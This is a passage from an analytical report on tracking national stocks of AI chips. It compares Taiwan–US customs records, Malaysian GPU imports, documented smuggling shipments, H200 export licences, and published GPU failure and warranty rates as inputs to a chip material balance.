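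For AI hardware, an even bigger problem is that the two sides disagree about the code. The Federal Reserve's monthly figures for trade from Taiwan to the United States add up to these totals for 2024, in billions of dollars:

| HS code | US record of imports from Taiwan | Taiwan's record of exports to the US |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 8471.80 | 6.7 | 31.8 |
| 8473.30 | 25.0 | 6.8 |
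| Total | 47.6 | 54.5 |

Under customs code 8471.80, Taiwan's recorded exports to the United States exceed recorded American imports from Taiwan by $25 billion, equal to more than 800,000 chips at $30,000 each. About $18 billion of this gap is recorded in the United States under 8473.30, probably because American importers declare many cards as computer parts. An analyst therefore has to add up the codes before comparing the two countries' records.

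A difference of $6.9 billion remains, or 230,000 chips at the same price. Freight would make the American figure the higher one, so it cannot explain the gap. Part of the difference may come from the US practice of recording imports by country of origin, which leaves out goods that Taiwan exported but another country made. For January to July 2025 the difference was only $2.1 billion, or about 3%. By then the figures for the first code, 8471.50, no longer matched, with the United States recording $27.6 billion and Taiwan $19.1 billion. A correction based on 2024 data would have become inaccurate within a few months.

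Timing matters less over longer periods. The United States recorded $1.4 billion more than Taiwan in January 2025 and $2.0 billion less in February, but the difference over the two months was $0.6 billion.

Smugglers can also easily evade mirror statistics. If a smuggler declares a crate of H100 servers as ordinary computers at both borders, the two countries' records match. The method works best when a smuggler lies to only one customs office, or declares the goods on departure but not on arrival.

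### The Malaysian import series

In early 2025, Taiwan's exports of graphics processors to Malaysia rose so fast that analysts began to suspect diversion. Ali (2025), in *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny*, gives the monthly values:

| Month in 2025 | Value |
|---|---|
| January | $1.12 billion |
| February | $0.63 billion |
| March | $1.96 billion |
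| April | $2.74 billion |
| Total | $6.45 billion |

The total was already 32% higher than for all of 2024. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* gives $3.6 billion for the first quarter, close to the $3.7 billion in Ali's figures. This comparison only checks that the figures were copied correctly, since both come from Taiwan's export data.

To convert the total into a number of chips, suppose that 85% of the value is AI hardware, give or take 10 percentage points, and that the value per chip is $30,000, give or take $6,000. The result is about 183,000 chips, with a standard deviation of about 42,000, or 23%, compared with the 5% assumed for the invented country's imports.

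The series is good evidence of large hardware shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia and of their timing. It cannot show which models were shipped, whether they stayed in Malaysia or who used them. Nvidia's accounts do not provide this information either, because the company reported revenue by customers' billing location.

The rise could have innocent explanations. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Malaysia was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026. Buyers also had a reason to hurry, because a US rule restricting chip exports to many countries was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, and a rush to beat that deadline would look the same in monthly data as a new smuggling route.

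Chips that stay in Malaysia can also serve Chinese users. Fortune (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of data, planning to train AI models in local data centres and take the models home. No chip crossed a border, so even a perfectly accurate material balance for Malaysia would show no gap.

A proper test would require a count of the chips in Malaysia's data centres. An accountant would add recorded re-exports to that count and compare the sum with total arrivals. If inspectors found 100,000 chips from the early 2025 shipments and there had been no re-exports, the gap would be 83,000, about two sigma. That would justify an inquiry, but a lower assumed price or a larger share of ordinary graphics cards would change the gap considerably.

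The most important later change came on 16 November 2026, when the US government tightened its licensing rules on advanced chips for data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Goel, in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*, reports extra requirements for foreign data centres that supply "significant volumes of computing power" to companies headquartered in China. Those requirements concern who uses the chips, which a customs declaration does not record.

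### Individual shipments

Published totals leave out the descriptions that shippers type on individual declarations. Investigators who can obtain these descriptions sometimes find the name of the chip in them. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that uses public records to trace illicit networks, identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

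C4ADS combined trade data with Chinese government records and company records. The trade data connect an exporter to a buyer, and the company records can show who owns them. In a similar case, *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by the open-source investigators All Eyes on Wagner, reports six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060 in total. They included consignments of 8 and 16 A100s from a Vietnamese company to a firm in Hong Kong. This is almost item accounting, since the records give the chip model, the quantity and the names of both companies, but they lack serial numbers.

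This evidence covers few of the chips thought to have been smuggled. The 50 shipments had an average value of about $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. At $30,000 per chip, they contained about 450 chips, less than 0.2% of the 290,000 H100e at the low end of the range for smuggled chips in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

C4ADS says that its figures almost certainly understate smuggling, since it counted only chips that the documents named. Smugglers are unlikely to write "H100" on a customs form unless they are careless or expect no one to check. No one can estimate the total from the 50 shipments without knowing how many smugglers name the chips. The descriptions may also be wrong, and a chip that passes through two countries could appear in two shipments.

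Chinese purchasing records can confirm that chips reached a buyer in China, but they provide little information about private companies, which do not have to publish their purchases. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each. Many of the chips were hidden in large orders that covered many products.

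Shipment records are much better at proving that a route exists than at measuring how many chips use it. They can also supply the prices needed to convert shipment values into unit counts. C4ADS separately examined the ownership of Megaspeed, which reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. The question in that case is whether the chips can be found.

### Licences for the H200

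Licence records have the opposite strengths. To sell a controlled chip to China, an exporter must tell the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) which chip it is, how many it wants to ship and who will receive them. These records are normally confidential, though the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks notes that the leaders of the relevant congressional committees can demand them.

In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, AMD's similar MI325X and weaker chips with case-by-case review. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out what applicants have to supply. They must certify that:

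- the computing power exported to China and Macau is less than half of what they have shipped to American customers for use in the United States
- the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers
- a third-party laboratory in the United States will test the chips
- the buyers have security procedures and will keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely

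They must also state how many units they have shipped in the United States. This gives an accountant a more direct figure than dividing revenue by an assumed price, if BIS checks it or shares it with someone who can.

The cap on H200 exports to China depends entirely on the number sold in the United States. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* describes the cap as 50% of the number of chips sold there, product by product, which gives the same result as a cap on computing power when the product is a single model. It cites analysts' estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, which would allow about 1 million for China. But Epoch AI estimates that about 1.3 million H200s had shipped worldwide by the start of 2026, which would allow 650,000 at most. The limits implied by these estimates differ by at least 350,000 chips.

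McGuire, a former US official, also argues that the Commerce Department would find it very hard to prove that any certification was knowingly false. The applications give some support to his view. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), all of them listed the risk of diversion as "low". Some of Nvidia's applications named two firms that Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called suspected "smuggling fronts". *The New York Times* had found that both had empty offices. Nvidia says that the licensing review took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions.

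The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records on 19 November 2026. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) puts the requests at 3.4 million chips and the approvals at more than 879,000. The BIS tables, dated 11 May, mark the approved transactions "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Seven of the nine entries EconoTimes lists are for exactly 75,000 chips, which looks more like a ceiling for each buyer than the size of an order.

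### Approved, shipped and admitted

According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s by May but had received none, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

China also controls imports of AI chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first H200 deliveries reached the mainland in August, on the condition that each company keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. CNA's sources said that by early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. They added that small quantities had also entered through intermediaries.

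On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping H200 chips to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cautions that this figure may include models other than the H200.

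An accountant could take China's imports of these chips from any of several records:

| Record | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Requested in licence applications | 3.4 million |
| Approved by BIS, December 2025 to May 2026 | about 880,000 (Nvidia and AMD) |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, early November | about 600,000 |
| Sold in Nvidia's August–October quarter | 80,000–96,000, at $25,000–30,000 each |
| Admitted to the mainland | perhaps 30,000–60,000, if "several" means three to six companies |

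The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 H200s is hard to reconcile with the others. At $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, more than six times the sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter. At least 225,000 of the approvals were for AMD chips, so Nvidia's licences up to May covered at most about 655,000. If the stockpile is real, Nvidia must have shipped nearly all of these or received more licences later. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that the group of licensed buyers was growing. Nvidia may also still own many of the chips and not yet have recorded a sale, or the two anonymous sources behind the figure may have been wrong.

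Officials could settle much of this by combining records they already hold. US exporters have to cite the licence in the electronic declaration for each shipment, so BIS could subtract actual shipments from the amount approved under each licence. The sales arrangement also creates an extra customs record, because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and chips bound for China first enter the United States, where importers pay a 25% tariff. The tariff applies to narrow ranges of computing power and memory bandwidth that fit the H200 and the MI325X, so the record identifies the chip almost by model, which is rare in customs data. Every $100 million of tariff revenue would represent $400 million of chips, or about 13,000 at $30,000 each. An accountant would have to subtract those chips from US imports when they are re-exported.

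The chips in Hong Kong also show why a balance needs a clear boundary. The US government counts sales to Hong Kong as sales to China, and Nvidia reports revenue from the two together, but they are separate customs territories. If the balance covers only the mainland, the 600,000 chips are not yet imports. If it includes Hong Kong, they are part of China's stock, though nobody has switched them on, and their computing power is about half of what Epoch AI credited to Chinese companies at the end of 2025. Beijing could turn them into mainland imports by approving their entry, without any new shipment from Nvidia.

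## Operating logs and measured failure rates

Factory, sales and customs records track chips entering and leaving a country, but not the chips that fail there. In the invented country, this attrition became the largest source of error in the balance once the factories had handed over their serial numbers. Data-centre operators' logs are the best evidence for estimating attrition more precisely. But failure rates calculated from published logs range from 0.4 to 1,600 per 100 chips per year, depending on which events the researchers counted as failures.

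### Four events called failure

Studies of data centres mostly call AI chips GPUs (graphics processing units), after the products from which Nvidia developed its accelerators. A "GPU failure" in these studies can be any of the following events:

- the chip's control software logs an error
- a job running on the chip stops
- a technician takes the chip out of service and puts another in its place
- the chip turns out to be beyond repair

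Only the death of a chip beyond repair reduces the stock, and it is the event that operators publish least about.

Logged errors are by far the most common. Nvidia's driver, the software through which a computer controls its GPUs, records faults as numbered XID codes. These faults can usually be fixed without replacing the chip. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a technical report by Lablup, which makes software for AI clusters, lists several remedies. If the chip has kept a memory error from spreading, restarting the program is enough. A fault in the links between GPUs requires a GPU reset. If a GPU "falls off the bus", meaning the server loses contact with it, engineers reboot the server.

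ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, logged 38,236 explicit failures on 9,600 GPUs in three months, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults. That is about 16 failures per chip per year, over roughly 2,400 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one chip in service for a year). Meta's engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over almost the same exposure while training their Llama 3 model. The two counts differ by a factor of about ninety, surely in part because ByteDance's engineers counted faults across a cluster, while Meta's counted the times one job stopped.

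Maintenance tickets are also a poor measure of how many chips have died. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41% of tickets for a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs were for hardware faults, 13% for problems with the building or its environment, and 46% for software faults. One ticket category is for GPUs whose uncorrected memory errors exceed a limit that ByteDance sets, so a company with a stricter limit would report more failures from identical chips.

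Training jobs stop more often than chips break, because a large job synchronises thousands of chips at every step and one bad cable or line of code can halt them all. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 of which were planned, for updates and similar work.

Counts of swapped hardware can overstate chip failures because operators often remove a whole server for a fault in one chip. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a language model on 480 GPUs in 60 servers, with four more servers in reserve. Hardware problems occurred almost every week, and each time the team replaced the affected server with a spare. At one swap a week, operators would remove about 400 chips a year from a cluster of 480. If each fault involved a single chip, seven of every eight chips removed would be healthy.

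Operators also remove the same servers repeatedly. In the cluster that Lablup studied, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions over 73 days. Engineers excluded some servers because they were slow and others as a precaution. A swapped-out chip may return from repair, so even an exact count of swapped chips is only an upper limit on the number lost.

### What the Llama 3 interruptions imply

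The most widely used public figures come from Llama 3. Meta trained it on up to 16,384 H100s, and its paper covers 54 days of the work. To get an annual rate, an analyst divides the number of events by the exposure:

Exposure = 16,384 × 54 ÷ 365 = 2,424 GPU-years

Annualised rate = events ÷ exposure

| Interruptions counted | Number | Rate per chip per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPU faults | 148 | 6.1% |
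| GPU faults and GPU memory faults | 220 | 9.1% |
| All GPU issues (58.7% of unexpected interruptions) | 246 | 10.1% |
| All unexpected interruptions | 419 | 17.3% |

Some secondary accounts differ. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* gives the share of GPU faults as 30.1%, which would be 126 interruptions and a rate of 5.2%, but 148 of the 419 interruptions is 35.3%. All the rates assume that all 16,384 chips were in use for the whole 54 days, and would be higher if fewer were.

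Each of these percentages would overstate permanent chip losses, even the 6% for GPU faults alone. Many faults clear after a reset or reboot. One unreliable chip can also stop a job several times, and each stop adds to the count. The GPU category includes errors in the links between chips, which may come from a connector rather than a chip. Adding memory faults raises the rate to 9%, but modern chips can often repair their own memory. The 10% figure also includes smaller GPU categories, with no evidence that those chips died.

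An interruption count can also miss dead chips. A GPU that fails during a test or in the spare pool doesn't stop a job, and a power fault could destroy several chips but cause only one interruption. These omissions are probably much smaller than the overcount, because most chips in a training cluster are running the job most of the time.

Earlier training runs show that interruption rates are a poor guide to how many chips die. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports more than 40 interruptions in two weeks when Meta trained an older model, OPT, on 992 A100s, the generation before the H100. That is an annual rate of about 105% per chip. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training jobs running, cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs, or about 108%. If each interruption had killed a chip, Meta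 would have had to replace the equivalent of every GPU in these jobs each year.

The Llama 3 rate for all unexpected interruptions is a sixth as high. The H100 may be a more reliable chip, but engineers had also learned to avoid crashes. The failure rate used in the material balance should not fall because of a software fix.

### Delta's errors and replacements

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) is a better source because it reports both errors and replacements for the same machines. It analyses logs up to March 2025 from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,056 AI chips. The logs cover 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days, a total of 11.7 million GPU-hours, or about 1,340 GPU-years.

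They selected errors that often require an engineer and left out two codes that users' programs usually cause. Faulty chips can repeat a message many times in a few seconds, so they counted identical messages in quick succession from the same GPU as one error. There were still 14,821 errors on the A100s and 1,821 on the H100s. Dividing by the exposure puts the two models on the same scale:

| Events per 100 chips per year | A100 | H100 |
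|---|---|---|
| Errors in the unit that manages access to memory | 807 | 714 |
| Errors in the GPU's system processor | 351 | 1.2 |
| Errors in the links between GPUs | 175 | 0 |
| Errors in contact with the power-management unit | 7.0 | 0 |
| Memory errors that the chip could not correct | 3.1 | 9.9 |
| GPU fell off the bus | 0.9 | 0 |
| Failed attempts to replace a faulty memory row | 0 | 3.3 |
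| GPUs replaced | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The memory-access errors in the top row make up 60% of all errors on the A100s and 95% on the H100s. A bug in a user's program can cause these errors, so they are weak evidence of damage to the chip.

The H100s had almost none of the other hardware errors. Cui and colleagues think this is probably because Delta's H100s share a module with an ordinary processor, which leaves fewer connections that can fail, and because Nvidia had improved its driver. H100s on separate boards, as in most AI servers, may not get the benefit of the shared module. A software update, such as a better driver, can also cut a fleet's logged error rate without making its chips last longer.

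H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often per chip as A100s, largely because each H100 has 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 40. Per gigabyte, the H100's error rate was about a third higher.

Both models can repair some of this damage by row remapping. When a row of memory cells fails, the chip replaces it with a spare row at the next reset. The A100s repaired all 34 of their uncorrectable errors this way, and the H100s repaired 16 of 24. Cui and colleagues blame the eight failures on a shortage of spare rows, because the H100 has far more memory than the A100 but the same maximum of 512. When remapping fails, a chip can still contain the error by stopping the program that is using the faulty memory and blocking off that area. Remapping and containment together limited the damage in about 92% of cases on the H100s and left the GPU usable.

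A chip under repair is offline but remains in the stock. One memory error put an H100 server out of service for about 19 hours. On average, Delta's servers were available 99.3–99.4% of the time. If a country with a million chips had the same availability, 6,000 to 7,000 of them would be offline at any moment, and inspectors counting chips electronically would have to try to reach those again later.

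Delta's operators replaced four A100s that would not start and two H100s with memory faults, which is 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year. Both rates are very uncertain because they are based on so few replacements. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and 0.1% to 3.0% for the H100s. If the two models had the same true rate, the H100s would account for at least two of the six replacements about 30% of the time.

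*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), a preprint on the same data, also connects errors with failed jobs. On the A100s, 14,821 logged errors led to about 3,300 failed jobs and four replaced chips. The system processor produced 3,857 errors, but only 31 jobs encountered one.

Delta's figures allow a rough correction of the Llama 3 rate. Excluding memory-access errors, which can be users' own bugs, about 119 job failures on Delta's A100s and 15 on its H100s coincided with GPU errors, or about 30 failures per replaced A100 and 7.5 per replaced H100. At those ratios, Llama 3's 246 GPU-related interruptions would have meant 8 to 33 replaced chips, or 0.3% to 1.4% a year. The correction is rough because three-quarters of Delta's jobs used a single GPU, while the Llama 3 job used thousands.

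Delta's figures may also understate chip losses in commercial data centres. The replacement count leaves out the testing period before the system opened to users, when operators replaced faulty hardware. Delta's chips were busy only 41–51% of the time and ran at about 40°C with liquid cooling. An AI company that keeps its chips near full load in a hotter building could well lose more.

### Newer and larger fleets

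Lablup's report provides some of the first public failure figures for Blackwell chips. It lists 17 failure events among 504 B200 chips over 55 days. Ten of these were GPU errors with an XID code, which is about 13% a year over 76 GPU-years. Five were link errors, two were memory errors, two were GPUs that had fallen off the bus, and one was a system-processor timeout. Lablup lists a restart, reset or reboot as the remedy for all ten, so the 13% is a rate of logged errors, and possibly no B200s failed permanently.

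Engineers may have to manage a 72-chip Blackwell rack as one unit because its chips depend on each other. Prabhudev and Ketkar write in *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale*, a Google Cloud post, that problems in these racks can affect several connected trays at once, but they don't give a failure rate. They describe two measures for Google's fleet, the average time between interruptions and the amount of useful work done, and neither counts lost chips. The attrition rate of Blackwell racks is a guess until an operator publishes its replacement figures.

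Nvidia engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026) write in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that at more than 10,000 GPUs "a 0.01% failure rate is a daily guarantee". If they mean 0.01% of chips per day, the annual rate is about 3.7%. But the sentence comes from a talk's abstract and illustrates the problem of scale, so an accountant should not treat it as a measurement.

In *Don't Predict, Prioritize* (KDD 2026), Ma, Pei and colleagues studied a production cluster of thousands of GPUs. They found that the exact timing of major failures was too random to predict from temperature, power and other readings. Ranking servers by their failure history worked better. The 5% of servers ranked riskiest had 64% of later failures, compared with 21% for the servers chosen by the existing system.

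Servers in the riskiest group failed about 34 times as often as other servers. The failure rate measured in a small cluster therefore depends heavily on whether the cluster happens to include a few of these servers. Failures also recur on the same machines, so the number of chips affected is smaller than the number of failures.

Sun and colleagues predicted specific faults with some success, giving a median warning of 17 to 36 hours for the faults they caught. In ByteDance's live system, about 80% of alerts for failed memory repairs proved correct within two days. If operators replaced a chip at every alert, about one swap in five would remove a chip that had not failed. In the offline test of power faults, only 22% of warnings were correct. As prediction spreads, operators may replace more working chips, which could raise replacement rates even if chips are no less durable.

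Some chips occasionally produce wrong results without reporting an error. *SDCs in the Wild*, by Zheng, Wang and colleagues, examined 23 such GPUs from a large production cluster. The usual benchmark tests missed more than 60% of these chips. Chips with this fault remain in the stock because they still run. They would complicate inspections, because a chip honestly retired for this fault could pass an ordinary test, just as a working chip falsely declared failed would.

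Spares are a larger problem for the count than any of these defects. Prabhudev and Ketkar write that companies can need 10–20% more hardware than the work requires, as a buffer against failures. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues calculated about 5% extra for a month-long job on 608 H100s. At these rates, a million working chips would need 50,000 to 200,000 spares, which may well exceed the number that die in a year. If a data centre's register listed only the chips in use, its spares would appear to be missing.

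### Early failures, wear-out and lifetime curves

Many kinds of equipment follow a "bathtub" curve, in which defective units fail early, the rest go through a long period with few failures, and the failure rate rises again as parts wear out. A single annual rate for chips would miss any such pattern because it implies that a chip is equally likely to fail in any year.

Delta shows the first two phases. During testing, Cui and colleagues found a critical error across the system every 0.15 hours on average. After Delta opened to users, errors came every 1.4 hours, almost ten times less often, with no clear trend after that. The two and a half years of records were too short for wear-out to appear. These are error rates, so permanent failures may not have fallen by the same factor, though the operators did replace hardware during testing.

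Evidence on wear-out comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) applies survival analysis to Titan's 18,688 GPUs. Medical researchers use this method to estimate how long patients live when many are still alive at the end of a trial. It suits GPUs because most still work when the study ends or when the operator removes them for other reasons.

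The calculation multiplies the shares that survive each period. Suppose a company has run 1,000 chips for at least a year and 20 died in their first year. Of the 980 survivors, 400 have also completed a second year or died during it, and 12 died. The chance of surviving two years is:

980/1,000 × 388/400 = 0.98 × 0.97 = 95.1%

Dividing the 32 failures by all 1,000 chips implies a two-year survival rate of 96.8%, which is too high because it counts 580 chips with only one year of service as having survived two.

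*SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of Titan's records, covers 19,319 GPUs and the first serious failure of each. It records 4,220 failures, of which 1,127 were GPUs falling off the bus and 3,093 were uncorrectable memory errors. Over the more than 100,000 GPU-years in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, that is roughly 4% a year. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes these as failures that "can lead to GPU replacement", so 4% is nearer to a replacement rate than to a rate of permanent loss. Titan's chips also lacked row remapping, which would now repair many of the memory errors that made up most of the total.

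The average hides large differences in GPU survival within the machine. Each Titan cabinet held three stacked cages of GPUs, with cold air entering at the bottom, and GPUs in the top cage had lower survival rates. Goedecke's blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* reads the published curves for the coolest cage as showing over 95% of GPUs still working after three years and, after six years, above 90% in the best positions and just over 60% in the worst.

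Those readings imply very different annual failure rates. If 95% of the GPUs survived three years, they failed at about 1.7% a year over that period. In the best positions, the rate stayed below 2%. In the worst positions, a drop in survival from 95% to 60% over the next three years implies a rate of about 15% a year.

An analyst who knew only that 60% of chips had survived six years would calculate a constant failure rate of about 8.5% a year. At that rate, 225,000 of a million new chips would fail in the first three years, compared with about 50,000 on the curve. Deducting failures at the constant rate would therefore remove 175,000 working chips from the book stock, and that many could disappear without creating a gap between the books and the physical stock.

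Titan's curves need caution too. Its operators had to rework the GPUs' mechanical assembly twice and their circuit boards once, and some failures may reflect faults in the boards. Replacements from a different batch may age differently, so *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) uses only the old batch. Failures also had common causes. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) allows for the effect of neighbouring cabinets, and this kind of analysis found a high correlation between the times of the two failure types. A national balance that treats each chip's failure as independent would understate the uncertainty, because a badly cooled building can ruin thousands of chips.

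Summit, Titan's successor at Oak Ridge, would be a more modern test, since it ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024. There seems to be no public survival curve for them. Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory had bought a second set of GPUs, but this is weak evidence that would rule out only very high failure rates.

Goedecke disputes a popular claim that AI chips last "three years at most" under heavy use. He traced it to an anonymous investor's post that quoted an anonymous Google engineer. If the claim were true, a balance would have to write off nearly every chip sold in 2023 by the end of 2026. In response, Goedecke cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020. The statement does not cover individual GPUs inside those servers, and Goedecke notes that Amazon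 might have replaced some from a stock of unused A100s.

Where an accountant knows when chips entered service, a lifetime curve gives the attrition for each year:

Expected deaths = sum over all ages of (chips of that age × chance that a chip of that age dies within the year)

For example, suppose 3% of chips fail in their first year, 1% in each of the next three, 5% in the fifth and 15% in the sixth. The first country in the table is buying chips quickly, and the second lost access to new ones two years ago. Each has a million chips.

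| Year of service | Chance of dying | Chips, growing country | Deaths | Chips, cut-off country | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 640,000 | 19,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1% | 260,000 | 2,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 300,000 | 15,000 |
| 6 | 15% | 0 | 0 | 300,000 | 45,000 |
| Total | | 1,000,000 | 22,800 | 1,000,000 | 64,000 |

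The same curve gives 2.3% attrition in one country and 6.4% in the other. An accountant who applied the rate measured in the growing country to the other would underestimate attrition by about 41,000 chips and find that many unaccounted for, even though none had been diverted. The error would be worst for countries under export controls, where the stock is ageing and rivals are most likely to suspect diversion.

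### A rate for the balance

The table converts the published evidence to a common scale. The last column assumes that no more chips permanently failed than operators replaced. For Llama 3, it uses the rough correction from Delta. For Delta, the estimate ranges from zero, if workshops repaired every replaced chip, to the upper end of the 95% range.

| Study | Chip | What the researchers counted | Rate per year | Likely permanent loss per year |
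|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (ByteDance) | Not stated | Explicit failures in a cluster | About 1,600% | No basis for an estimate |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | H100 | Job interruptions: GPU faults; with memory; all GPU issues | 6%; 9%; 10% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Lablup | B200 | GPU errors with a code | 13% | Unknown, possibly zero |
| Cui and colleagues | A100 | Replacements after testing | 0.4% | 0–0.9% |
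| Cui and colleagues | H100 | Replacements after testing | 0.8% | 0–3% |
| *SSH-Net* (Titan) | K20X | First serious failure of each GPU | About 4% | Up to 4% |
| Goedecke (Titan's coolest cage) | K20X | GPUs that stopped working, from survival curves | Under 2% in years 1–3; up to 15% in years 4–6 | Up to the same rates |

For a stock of mostly young chips, a permanent loss of 0.5% to 3% a year fits this evidence best. The lower end is close to Delta's replacement rate, and the upper end allows for early failures, hotter buildings and heavier use. If workshops repair many of the chips that operators replace, the true rate could be below 0.5%. An ageing stock needs a higher range, but there is not yet enough public data to estimate it for any chip that matters today.

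The companies that run large fleets could narrow these ranges quickly. If failures are independent, the relative error in their count is about one divided by the square root of the count, so 100 failures would give the rate to within about 10%. If 1% of chips fail each year, it takes 10,000 GPU-years to observe 100 failures. A cloud company with 100,000 chips accumulates that many GPU-years in about five weeks, and its failure records would be more useful to an accountant than all the published studies. Clustered failures would require somewhat more data, and a rate measured in one company's data centers might not hold in another's.

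Without such records, an accountant might consider annual failure rates from 2% to 9%. The lower rate is within the range that fits a young stock, and the higher one assumes that every GPU or memory fault that interrupted Llama 3 training permanently disabled a chip. For a million chips in service, the accountant would deduct 20,000 chips a year at 2% and 90,000 at 9%. That difference of 70,000 chips could hide a diversion if the accountant deducts too much, or make an honest country appear to be missing chips if the accountant deducts too little.

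If every rate between 2% and 9% were equally likely, the standard deviation of the attrition estimate would be about 20,000 chips. That is slightly more error than the invented country's accountant could have had and still caught a diversion of 100,000 chips 95% of the time. The error is also systematic, so it accumulates each year. If a country kept a million chips in service and its accountant assumed a rate at one end of the range when the true rate was at the other, the books would be off by 350,000 chips after five years.

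## Repair, retirement, resale and destruction records

An operator's failure log usually ends when a technician removes the chip from its server. The chip may then go back to the supplier or on to an independent workshop, a warehouse, a second-hand buyer or a recycler. Different people record each step, and some steps leave no record that an accountant could find.

| What happens to the chip | Who may record it | What is usually missing |
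|---|---|---|
| The owner returns it under warranty | The owner, the server maker and the chip company | Public figures on the number of returns |
| An independent workshop repairs it | The workshop and its customer | Any entry that reverses an earlier write-off |
| A workshop takes parts from it | Often nobody | Which package is now on which board |
| The owner sells it | The seller and the buyer, on an invoice | Any central register of sales |
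| The owner stores it | The owner's asset register | Often any trace once the owner has written it off |
| A recycler scraps it | The recycler, by serial number or by weight | Proof that the chip was dead and stayed dead |

### Warranty returns

Nvidia's warranty normally lasts three years, and the company usually replaces chips that fail in that time, according to industry sources in BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story. These exchanges leave the number of chips unchanged but can still cause errors in a national balance. For example, a country's data centres might send 10,000 dead chips abroad and receive 10,000 replacements. If the accountant adds the replacements as imports but misses the returns, the book stock is 10,000 too high and that many chips appear to be missing. If the accountant subtracts the returns twice, as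 exports and as irreparable failures, the book stock is 10,000 too low.

Nvidia publishes what returns and warranty claims cost, in millions of dollars:

| | Six months to July 2025 | Six months to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability at the start | 1,290 | 2,807 |
| Added for expected claims | 1,090 | 720 |
| Used to settle claims | 236 | 589 |
| Liability at the end | 2,144 | 2,938 |

The additions are a poor measure of failures because they reflect what Nvidia expects. They fell by a third between the two periods while the company's revenue almost doubled. About 80% of the additions in the first period came in a single quarter, which may mean that Nvidia expected problems with one product.

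The money used is closer to a count of returns, but converting it to a number of chips requires a cost per claim. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. If every claim in the first half of 2026 had cost Nvidia that much, the $589 million used would have covered about 92,000 chips, compared with about 16,000 at a selling price of $37,200. Doubling these figures and dividing by the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025 gives annual rates of 2.6% and 0.5%.

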